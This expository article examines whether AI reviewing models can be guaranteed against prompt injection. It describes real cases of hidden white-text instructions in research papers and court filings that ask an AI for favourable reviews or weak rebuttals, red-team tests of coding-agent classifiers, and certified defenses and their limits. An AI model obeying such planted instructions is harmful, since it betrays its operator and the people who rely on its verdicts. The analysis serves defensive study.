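# Whether a reviewing model can be guaranteed against prompt injection

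## Reviewing models and prompt injection

A reviewing model, or reviewer for short, is a language model that reads material other people wrote and returns a verdict on it, such as a score, an approval or a flag. Other decisions depend on that verdict, such as whether a journal accepts a paper, a company ships code or a program makes a payment. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows whoever wrote the text instead of its operator, the person or organization that deployed it. Reviewers are an obvious target because the people under review supply most of what the reviewer reads and usually care a lot about the verdict.

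### Five kinds of reviewer

The most familiar kind of reviewing model is the paper reviewer, which reads a manuscript and writes a referee report, often with a score or a recommendation. Jones (2026) reported in *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* that two Harvard professors who have their own peer-review service now rate AI-written reviews above the best human ones by every measure. Many publishers still forbid referees to use such tools.

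A code reviewer reads a proposed change to software and approves or rejects it. Its input includes the changed lines, the code comments beside them and the contributor's description of the change. A judge model scores another model's answer or picks the better of two answers. Developers use judges to compare models and to produce the scores that a model learns from in training.

An injection detector, or detector, is a separate classifier or model that flags suspected injections before the main reviewer runs or alongside it. It is also a reviewer, because it reads the same hostile text and its verdict (suspicious or clean) determines what happens next. An action classifier guards an agent, which is a model that runs commands, sends messages or edits files on someone's behalf. The classifier reads each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it.

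For each kind it helps to ask who writes the text, who runs the model and who pays when the verdict is wrong.

| Reviewer | Who writes the text | Who runs the model | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper reviewer | Authors who want acceptance | A referee, a journal or a conference | The journal, its readers and competing authors |
| Code reviewer | Contributors, some of them strangers | The owner of the software | The owner and everyone who uses the software |
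| Judge of answers | Another model, which may repeat text from elsewhere | A developer or the organizer of a benchmark | Whoever chooses or trains a model by the scores |
| Injection detector | Anyone whose text can reach the main system | The operator of the main system | That operator and its users |
| Action classifier | The agent, which may repeat text from web pages, emails and files | The company that deploys the agent | The user whose data or money the agent can reach |

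The party that runs the model is often not the party harmed when an injection succeeds. This separation is widest in peer review, where a referee may paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot without telling anyone. The journal then relies on a model that it did not choose and cannot harden. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal prohibit referees from using AI, but Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) concede in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that the journal cannot verify what type of model a referee uses. Litigation is similar. Smith (2026), a London litigation lawyer, argues in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that the reader most likely to run a party's document through AI software is perhaps the opposing lawyer rather than the judge.

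Text is untrusted if a possible attacker could have written it. This covers many documents, but some are more likely than others to contain an attack. Smith points out that most documents in a legal disclosure exercise predate the dispute, so their authors had no reason to address anyone's software. He sees the main risk in what people write once they expect to litigate. His reassurance about older documents does not extend to a manuscript under review or a code change from an unknown programmer, since its author wrote it for the reviewer.

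### How an injection reaches the model

In code review, for example, the operator writes standing instructions that give the model the project's rules, the faults to look for and the format for its verdict. When a contributor submits a change, ordinary software fetches it and combines it with those instructions, usually adding labels to mark the boundary between them. The model receives the combined text as one sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that language models process, and generates its output token by token with the whole sequence as input. A program then extracts the verdict from the output and either adds the change to the project's software or rejects it.

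The contributor's text therefore has no separate channel. The labels sit in the same sequence as everything else, and whether the model follows them depends on its training, not on a rule that the computer enforces. Providers told Smith that their platforms treat uploaded documents as untrusted reference data, distinct from trusted instructions, and add further safeguards. They also accepted that no system can certify a document as completely free of prompt injection.

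A file can also contain text that a model reads but a person does not see. Masnick (2026), in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, quotes Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel's warning that an AI assistant summarizing a brief reads the file's full text layer, not only the visible text. A judge would not notice white letters on a white page, but the software would read them as ordinary text. An injection does not need to be hidden if no person looks at the material before the model does.

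An injection is direct when the attacker addresses the model as its user, for instance by typing into a chat window. It is indirect when it arrives inside material that the operator asked the model to process. Reviewing models mostly face the indirect form, since people who submit papers, code changes and court filings can usually reach the model only through their work.

Hardening is any change to the reviewer's prompt, training or input filtering that is meant to make injections fail. An operator might add an instruction to disregard commands inside the submitted material, train the model on examples of attacks, or screen its input with a detector. The attacker can respond with a variant, a reworded, translated, re-encoded or relocated form of an injection meant to have the same effect. The number of possible variants is a large part of why it is difficult to guarantee anything.

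A technical note for Brazilian judges by CIJMG (2026), the intelligence center of the Minas Gerais courts, distinguishes hallucination, where a model produces false statements and a careless user fails to check them, from prompt injection, which is always deliberate. This difference matters for any guarantee because a reviewer that errs by accident on one change in a thousand may err much more often when someone is searching for changes it gets wrong.

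### Hidden prompts in research papers

In 2025 reporters found 17 preprints, from 14 academic institutions, that contained hidden requests for favorable reviews. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the practice as a legitimate test of whether referees were breaking the rules on AI. Zhicheng Lin's commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects that defense because the instructions consistently served the authors. This seems right, since a trap for lazy referees needs the model to leave a recognizable trace, which doesn't require praise for the paper.

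In a November 2026 case, the hidden text even survived into a published article. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reported that Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, had raised the alarm on LinkedIn about an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. The article, by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, contained a request for an AI reviewer to write a positive report without criticism. The request was in white type too small to read, in the data availability statement, which few people read closely.

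Taylor & Francis announced the retraction on November 19. In the notice, quoted in Times Higher Education, the publisher said the authors had confirmed including a hidden prompt in the revised manuscript. "Revised" suggests that they added it after a first round of comments, but the notice doesn't give their reasons. Nobody has shown that the prompt worked. The publisher retracted the article for a breach of editorial policy, not for a corrupted review, and neither of these accounts identifies a model that read the manuscript.

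Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) covers that retraction and a separate discovery by Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for misconduct in published research. Brown was searching for hidden prompts out of curiosity when he found one in a preprint, in a text box inside a figure, written in tiny letters that matched the color of the graph. He could see no reasonable way to read it except as an instruction to an AI reviewer. The journal version lacks the text box. It is unknown whether any referee's model read the preprint or gave a different assessment because of the box.

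Conference organizers have produced better evidence that models in everyday use follow hidden text. In 2026, a team led by Nihar Shah, scientific integrity chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), hid instructions in all submitted papers telling a model to include certain telltale phrases in its report. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the team identified hundreds of referees this way. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, the conference caught about 2 percent of authors, who had to review other submissions as a condition of submitting, and rejected their papers.

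In those cases the referee was the operator, the organizers wrote the injection, and the model did what the organizers wanted. This is prompt injection in the full sense, though its purpose was benign. It is limited evidence about verdicts, because getting a model to add a stock phrase to a report is easier than getting it to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The 2 percent is also not a success rate, because a model that ignored the hidden text left no trace. The method had a side effect at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which used hidden text in the same year. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told reporters that he had at first rejected a paper because he mistook the organizers' text for the authors' own.

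### Hidden prompts in court filings

On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, punished two lawyers for the same practice. They had used white text on the white background of a petition to instruct any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other orders it received. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the ruling the first public precedent of its kind in Brazil.

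The court uses Galileu, a generative AI system that helps judges and their staff analyze filings and draft decisions. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspect content. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* adds that the judge decided after human verification. He fined the lawyers 10 percent of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, though he found that the text had done no concrete procedural harm.

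Which model the lawyers meant to target is disputed. According to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they denied wanting to manipulate the judge and said they had aimed at the defense brief, which opposing counsel would write. The wording of the text gives their account some support, since defendants are the ones who contest petitions. The judge held that the text could have spoiled either a defense brief or a draft judgment. TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale* reports that the defendant never responded; if so, there was no defense brief for the text to affect.

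A second Brazilian case followed in June, when the bar in the state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands in a petition. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) says the commands could influence AI systems that might read the file, but does not report that they influenced any.

In the Connecticut case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in tiny white type in a motion of July 24, 2026. The instructions directed any AI model to agree with his filing and to help undo a clerk's ruling against him. A person noticed the odd white space this left, but accounts differ on who it was. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) credits someone working for the court, while *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush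 and Gray, 2026) credits Judge Walter Spader Jr. himself, who was reading on paper. The plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, the last on the morning of the hearing about possible sanctions. At that hearing he described the original instructions as an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages as a joke.

Judge Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the plaintiff's hidden instructions had no court model to sway. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes his view that the attempt itself was wrong and could have reached any tool a reader of the filing used. He withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically. Journalists at 404 Media later gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*,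 ChatGPT came out against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, responded that it had noticed and ignored them. This was one trial of one model, and a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what caused that answer.

These attempts were crude, which is partly why people know about them. Smith makes the same point about the two court cases, saying that a competent injection may show none of the signs that gave these away. We therefore cannot tell from the public record how many papers and filings contain injections, or how many injections went unnoticed.

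### An invented example with numbers

Because the real cases lack totals, this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a software company uses a model to approve or reject 10,000 code changes a year from outside contributors, and 50 of those changes carry an injection meant to win approval for code the model would otherwise reject. The company wants the good changes among the other 9,950, so it cannot protect itself by rejecting everything.

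The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended result in a given test. If the company's reviewer had a rate of 10 percent against these 50 changes, it would approve five of them in a year; at 2 percent, it would approve one. The company does not know its true rate. At best, it has a rate from a test, which depends on the kind of test used. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defense and revises the attack until it works. For example, a contributor whose change is rejected can submit a variant the next day.

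## What a guarantee could mean

The invented company has a success rate from a test, but it would prefer a promise. The strongest promise it could ask for fits on one line. Let d be a document and V(d) the reviewer's verdict on it. Let A be a set of alterations, such as adding a sentence or changing a font, and let a(d) be the document after alteration a. The guarantee is then:

V(a(d)) = V(d), for every document d and every alteration a in A

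The equation means that an attacker who can only make the alterations in A cannot change the verdict on any document. It assumes that the reviewer always returns the same verdict on the same text. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the operator has to switch the randomness off or require the equation to hold on every run.

### Which alterations the guarantee covers

If A contains every possible alteration, any document can be turned into any other, so the reviewer must give every document the same verdict to satisfy the equation. The same is true if attackers can only add text, because any paper can be produced by adding text to an empty document and must therefore receive the empty document's verdict. Only a reviewer that ignores its input could meet this guarantee, so any useful guarantee has to leave some alterations out of A. This argument doesn't depend on any facts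 about language models.

Invisible text is a much easier case. Suppose a court clerk prints each filing and scans it back in before the model reads it. White letters on a white page disappear, so the model receives the same input whether or not the filing contained them. The equation then holds for white-on-white text with any model, even one that follows every instruction it reads. But the guarantee covers only text that printing and scanning remove. Tiny gray letters might survive, and an attacker can always write the instruction in ordinary type.

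A limit on length, such as at most k added words, falls between these cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and k = 10, there are about 10^47 possible ten-word sequences, even before counting the places an attacker could put them. No test could try them all, so the company would need a proof. Some of the allowed additions should also change the verdict. Adding "not" to a theorem can make a correct paper wrong, and one extra word in a program can open a security hole. A reviewer that met this guarantee for every document would have to miss some of these faults.

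The company could ask for a weaker guarantee that no alteration ever turns a rejection into an approval. That has a similar problem, because a contributor who repairs a faulty change deserves approval. The company really wants A to contain all the text that sways the reviewer without improving the work, but nobody has a mechanical rule for identifying that text. Deciding whether an added sentence is a manipulation or a relevant fact requires judging the submission, which is the job the company gave the reviewer.

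### Four claims called guarantees

People use the word "guarantee" for at least four different claims about a reviewer.

| Claim | What it promises | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | No injection changes the verdict | A proof that covers every injection an attacker could write | One injection that works |
| Certified within a limit | No alteration within a stated limit changes the verdict | A proof, plus evidence that its assumptions hold for the model in use | One alteration within the limit that works; a false assumption removes the proof's support |
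| Structural | The verdict may be wrong, but the harm it can cause has a known limit | An analysis of everything the surrounding software lets a wrong verdict set off | Harm beyond the limit |
| Statistical | Attacks from a given source succeed at no more than a stated rate, with stated confidence | Enough independent trials with attacks from that source | A clearly higher rate in a fresh sample from the same source |

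Testing can disprove a universal guarantee but never prove one, because there is always another injection to try. Impossibility proofs also challenge this kind of guarantee most directly. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of input filters cannot make every output safe. They add that their result does not rule out better training, a different architecture or a defense that gives up some usefulness.

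A certificate can fail even when its mathematics is correct, because its assumptions may be false. SmoothLLM is a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its developer forbids. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority result. Its certificate assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once k or more of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and one of the curves they fitted levels off at about 4 percent instead of reaching zero. They therefore assumed only that attacks fail with at least a certain probability after k changes. In one example, they set that probability at 90 percent for ten changed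 characters, because their curve put the attack success rate at 9.7 percent. The new certificate is more realistic, but it depends on a measured rate that may differ for other models and attacks.

A structural guarantee depends on ordinary software instead of the reviewing model. For example, the company might let an approval release a change only to a test machine with no customer data and no network connection. An injection could still cause a wrong approval, but it could not leak customer records from that machine. Ordinary software has faults too. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a September 2026 update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed a network block list that had let some listed addresses through.

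A statistical guarantee depends as much on where the attacks come from as on how many there are. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turned general-purpose models into detectors by changing only their instructions. Their method tests candidate instructions on labeled examples and certifies those with which, at 90 percent confidence, the detector misses no more than a chosen share of attacks. They tried limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent on two sets of prompt injections. Every certified detector stayed within its limit on fresh examples from the same set.

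This meant blocking harmless inputs too. With GPT-4o mini and a 10 percent limit, one version of the method missed only 2 percent of the indirect injections but let through 58 percent of the harmless material. With a 30 percent limit, it let through 86 percent of the harmless material.

Jawad and colleagues assume that the examples used for certification and later attacks are independent draws from the same distribution. They warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the model can void the guarantee, and that it does not cover adaptive attackers. This is a serious restriction for a reviewing model, because a submission's author chooses the text with the reviewer in mind and has no reason to match the examples used for certification.

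### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a good result for working through the statistics. Auto mode combines an action classifier with separate probes that look for planted instructions in the web pages and files the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test this setup against indirect prompt injection.

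Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic and ran each ten times. An attack counted as a success if it led to an action that would have irreversibly harmed the user outside the test, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The same evaluation covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time in its Auto-review mode and 19.03 percent in its Full Access mode, which would be 42 and 137 of 720 attempts. Anthropic cautions that the results could be different with the new version of Auto-review, which OpenAI released shortly before the results came out.

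With auto mode off, the success rate against the Claude models averaged only 0.09 percent, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the zero is mostly evidence of how well the underlying models resist attacks. The test was also static, with attacks optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

A run of zeros does not show that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

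p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720 the bound is about 0.42 percent, or roughly 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a test like this one would show no failures less than one time in twenty. The exact formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard method that Jawad and colleagues use for their detectors.

The figure of 0.42 percent assumes that all 720 attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. Ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, so a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs always agree, the test contains only 72 independent results and the bound rises to about 4.1 percent, roughly ten times as high. The right figure probably lies between the two, but it could exceed 4.1 percent if the scenarios share a weakness, for example because the same people wrote the attacks.

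In another test of Opus 5, successful attacks clustered in some scenarios. Anthropic's system card, the report published with the model, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with auto mode's safeguards off. Only 0.56 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Counting each attempt as independent evidence would therefore overstate what the test established.

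Neither 0.42 nor 4.1 percent limits the success rate of attacks unlike those in the 72 scenarios. Crosley recounts that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later reported an attack from outside the set that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. This result is consistent with the zero in 720 because the evaluation never sampled that attack. It would refute a universal guarantee, but Anthropic had not offered one and had written that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". According to Crosley, the company told Rehberger that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and made the structural claim that the real boundary is isolating the agent's computer and controlling its network access.

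The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation the day after Anthropic published the zero. When Rehberger's report appeared, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. The report therefore would not contradict a guarantee whose set A contained only planted instructions, even though a user suffers the same loss whether or not the attack uses them.

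### How small rates add up

The company expects 50 attacks a year and would like all of them to fail. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in m attacks is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

A reviewer that stops 99 attacks in 100 (p = 1 percent) and faces 50 attacks in a year (m = 50) would have a 39.5 percent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of approving at least one bad change that year. If p were 0.1 percent, the chance would drop to 4.9 percent.

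The company can put the bounds from the Trajectory Labs test into the same formula, but only as an illustration, because that test concerned a coding agent. A success rate of 0.42 percent gives a 19 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attacks, and a rate of 4.1 percent gives an 88 percent chance. These rates are upper bounds, so the true risk may be far lower, but a test of this size cannot rule them out even if no attack succeeds. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of a successful attack is below 5 percent, the company would need to test about 2,900 independent attacks, drawn from the same source as the attacks it will face, and see none succeed.

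The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of success and that no outcome affects another. Real attempts break these assumptions in two ways, one of which makes the formula too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Claude model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success at that rate would be 38 percent within ten tries and 99 percent within 100, but the measured figures were 33.6 and 63 percent. This is probably because some targets resist almost every attack, so repeated attempts on them rarely succeed.

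The formula is too optimistic if the attacker learns from failed attempts. Suppose a contributor's first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and each rejection teaches them enough to add one percentage point to the next. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 43 percent, compared with under 10 percent if the rate had stayed at 1 percent. Even 50 attempts without learning would give a lower chance than these ten. The increments are invented, but a static test can't measure the real ones. This is one reason NIST, the US standards institute, wants evaluations of agent hijacking to be adaptive.

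Real attackers face limits that a test can remove. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The company running the reviewing model could block a contributor after a few suspicious changes. Blocking helps less when the contributor can open a new account or practice in private on a copy of the same model.

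Repeated attacks are also not independent, because an injection that works once can work again. Suppose 50 companies use the same reviewer, and an attacker sends all of them the same text, which has a 1 percent chance of working on that reviewer. If the reviewer responds identically everywhere, there is a 1 percent chance that all 50 companies approve the bad change, and otherwise none do. The expected number of wrong approvals is 0.5, the same as for 50 independent attacks, but independent attacks would almost never succeed at more than a few companies at once.

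## Whether a model can keep instructions apart from data

These calculations take the attack success rate as given. The rate for planted instructions would be zero if the reviewer never treated anything in a submission as an instruction. Some researchers argue that no ordinary language model can meet that condition, however well its developers train it.

### One table and one sequence

A language model first converts each token to a vector, or list of numbers, by looking it up in an embedding table. The table holds one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, so the token "approve" starts with the same vector whether it appears in the operator's rules or in a comment in the submitted code. The model also encodes each token's position in the sequence, but the position doesn't show who wrote the token.

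The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position with information from that position and earlier ones. Just before the reviewer produces its verdict, attention computes a weighted sum at the last position:

update = Σ αⱼWhⱼ (over the operator's tokens) + Σ αⱼWhⱼ (over the submission's tokens)

Here hⱼ is the current vector at position j, W is a matrix of learned numbers, and αⱼ is the weight on position j, which the model calculates from the vectors. The formula shows two sums to make clear where the information comes from, but the model computes a single sum and uses the same W for both kinds of token. If the operator repeats an instruction after the submission, the vectors for that instruction soon contain information from the submission too.

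Special tokens called role markers usually separate the operator's text from the submission by showing where a system instruction, a user's message or a retrieved document begins. Their vectors come from the same table as those of other tokens and affect the verdict through the same attention step, so they keep instructions apart from data only as far as the model has been trained to treat the text they mark differently. Software can strip copies of the markers from a submission so that a contributor cannot forge one, but this helps only to the extent that the model relies on the markers.

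A model may not rely much on role markers, which label text as, for example, a user's message or the model's reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors) to recognize the role marker around a passage of ordinary web text. The probes saw identical passages inside every marker, so they could learn only the marker's effect. The team then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct markers, the probes gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85 percent of being the model's reasoning. Without any markers, the figure was 83 percent. When the team marked the whole conversation as a user's message, it was 85 percent again, and the probability of "user" for those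 passages was only 2 percent. The style of the text seemed to determine its role, whatever the marker.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the probes measured more of this confusion. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent for the injections with the lowest measured confusion to 70 percent for those with the highest. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. The probes can't establish this, because information about the marker could survive in parts of the vectors that they don't detect. But that information would not make a reviewer safer if the reviewer made little use of it.

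### How databases keep commands and data apart

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it. Suppose a journal's website lets readers search for papers by author. A careless program pastes whatever the reader types into a command written in SQL, the standard database language. A reader who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change what the command does. With a parameterized query, the program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and supplies the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills in the blank, which guarantees that it will treat any name as a value, whatever characters the name contains and even if nobody has tested it.

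David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 8, 2025) that language models have no equivalent of the parameterized queries that prevent SQL injection. His example is a reviewing model that scores job applicants' CVs, one of which contains hidden text asking for approval. A developer can label the CV as data, but the model turns the label, the instructions and the CV into tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as these queries prevent SQL injection, and advises developers to limit the damage instead.

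The comparison correctly identifies a missing mechanism, but next-token prediction alone doesn't make separation impossible. A model that perfectly predicted an honest, attentive referee's report would ignore a planted request for praise, because the referee would.

The reviewer's task may be a harder obstacle. A database can match an author's name against its records without understanding the name, but a reviewer has to understand the submission, including any instructions in it. For example, a code change may come with a note to run the tests in a certain order, and a reviewer that ignored every instruction in the submission would misjudge the change. So the reviewer has to let the submission influence the verdict in some ways but not others, and no grammar separates the two the way SQL's grammar separates commands from values.

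### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar, in their June 2026 preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that no defense inside a model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if the model processes trusted and untrusted text through one embedding table and one set of layers.

They define prevention through a property they call semantic-faithful control. Let s be the operator's instructions, u an untrusted text and Y(s, u) the probabilities the model gives to each possible control decision, such as refusing a request or authorizing a tool. A reviewer's approval of a code change is a decision of much the same sort. The property requires that:

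if u and u′ have the same meaning for the task, then Y(s, u) = Y(s, u′)

This resembles the guarantee V(a(d)) = V(d), where A contains only alterations that preserve meaning. A reviewer may reject a paper for its claims, but the verdict must not change because someone re-encodes the text or appends a meaningless string.

The definition depends heavily on how "the same meaning" is read. Pant and colleagues read it narrowly, to cover only changes of encoding and meaningless additions. On that reading, a reviewer could approve every paper that contains a request for approval, in any encoding, and still have the property, because it would treat all versions of the request alike. To exclude that reviewer, the definition would have to count a paper with the request and the same paper without it as equivalent. As with the set A, there is no mechanical rule for deciding such equivalence.

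The proof starts from provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from. Imagine a guesser who sees one of the model's internal vectors and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the guesser can achieve is:

error = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all, so the guesser can be right every time only if TV is 1.

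The distributions must overlap at the embedding table, because trusted and untrusted text share words. Pant and colleagues compared four public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5 and 82.3 percent of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on whether the text was split with Mistral's, Llama's or Qwen's vocabulary. The two frequency distributions overlapped by 52 to 55 percent. This overlap equals 1 − TV, so a guesser shown a single token would be wrong about 26 or 27 percent of the time.

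A model sees each token with its surroundings. A token's vector in a later layer reflects the role marker before it and the text around it, and could in principle show perfectly where the token came from. The paper assumes, without deriving it, that these later vectors overlap between instructions and data.

Another premise, called an exposed control path, is that attention puts some weight on the untrusted tokens at a position that affects the decision. Any reviewer whose verdict depends on the submission meets this condition. This means an injection can influence the verdict, but not necessarily enough to change it.

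The next step is the finite-coverage lemma. A text has unlimited equivalents, or at least far more than anyone could list, but developers train and test on a finite set T. Some equivalent text u* is therefore always outside T. Correct decisions on all of T do not prove that the model will decide correctly on u*, unless something in the architecture forces it to treat u* like the other equivalents.

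### The gap in the proof

So far the argument shows that training on T cannot guarantee the right decision on u*. In the last step, Pant and colleagues infer that the required equation fails for u* and some equivalent text in T. But the equation can hold without anyone having proved that it does. For example, a reviewer could have a shared embedding table and ordinary attention, but a final layer that ignores everything before it and always returns "reject". Watching it reject any finite number of papers would not prove that it will reject the next one, but it gives any two equivalent texts the same verdict, so it has the property that the proof is supposed to rule out.

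A defender of the theorem could object that the submission has no influence on this reviewer's verdict, so the exposed control path is missing. A second reviewer, whose verdict depends only on the first word of the submission, answers this objection. Suppose two texts count as equivalent if they differ only in meaningless strings added at the end. The theorem is meant to hold for any nontrivial notion of equivalence, and this one gives every text infinitely many equivalents. The submission now influences the verdict, but none of the permitted additions can change it. Neither reviewer is useful, but both refute the inference from "not certified" to "false". A proof that useful reviewers must fail would need a premise about usefulness, which this proof lacks.

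The assumption that vectors overlap in later layers also has weak support. The authors ran 300 texts from each source through Llama 3.1 8B, averaged the internal vectors for each text, and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two groups of vectors. It was 0.606 at layer 0, 0.908 at layer 8, 0.885 at layer 16, 0.805 at layer 24 and 0.755 at layer 31. They interpret the decline after layer 8 as a sign that the model partly separates instructions from user text but cannot sustain the separation.

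Their measure can't establish that the two groups of vectors overlap, because it depends on how similar the vectors are, not on whether any coincide. Suppose all the instruction vectors were at one point and all the user vectors at another, with a similarity of 0.59 on the measure's scale from 0 to 1. The discrepancy would be √(2 − 2 × 0.59), or about 0.91, which matches the highest value they found. But the two groups wouldn't overlap, so TV would be 1 and the guesser would never be wrong.

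Evidence from other models is mixed. The probes of Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can internally represent text from one role much like text from another. But Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found that after several layers of processing in ordinary models, a simple classifier could reliably, though not perfectly, tell instruction tokens from data tokens. They deliberately made this harder by putting an instruction in the data part of about half the prompts. Nobody had written these prompts to fool the classifier, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model's internal representations of instructions and data overlap.

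Pant and colleagues also ran a behavioral test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the rules of a financial service and tried five kinds of injection on each. Both models refused all five. The injections changed the length and wording of the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not violate their property, since the decision to refuse stayed the same. Five refusals per model are also weak evidence of safety. By the formula for a run of zeros, they are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 45 percent for each model, even if the attempts were independent.

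The authors conclude from this test that training only patches an architectural weakness. They argue that the two models have identical internal geometry and differ only in learned behavior, but their measurements don't support the claim of identical geometry. They report layer distances only for Llama, and the share of prompt vocabulary that also occurs in user messages was 65.7 percent with Llama's vocabulary and 82.3 percent with Mistral's.

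The finite-coverage lemma still holds, since it needs neither the overlap assumption nor the last step. Training and testing alone cannot certify that a reviewer will treat every variant of a text alike. Engineers can sometimes prove more about ordinary software by analyzing the program itself, and in principle someone could analyze a trained model too, because it is also a fixed mathematical function. The theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it only covers models whose good behavior rests on finite training.

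The paper's conclusion may still be true of the models people use now. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers found meaningless strings that made several well-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Those attacks are direct evidence that the models lacked the property, and better evidence than the theorem.

### Architectures that mark provenance

Pant and colleagues say their result does not apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block attention from one to the other, or leave the decision to software outside the model. They also exempt models in which every token carries a mark of its origin that the attacker cannot alter, and name ASIDE as an early example.

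ASIDE changes only how tokens are embedded. The software that assembles the input marks each segment as instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors, while the model rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees. It replaces each pair of numbers (x, y) in the vector with (−y, x), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original but is perpendicular to it. "Approve" in the operator's rules and "approve" in a submission therefore start from different vectors, and no wording in the submission can undo the rotation. The rotation adds no learned parameters, but developers have to fine-tune an existing model to work with the rotated vectors.

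Zverev and colleagues did this with six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using about 52,000 ordinary task examples and no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation but with role markers and a prompt that explained which part was data.

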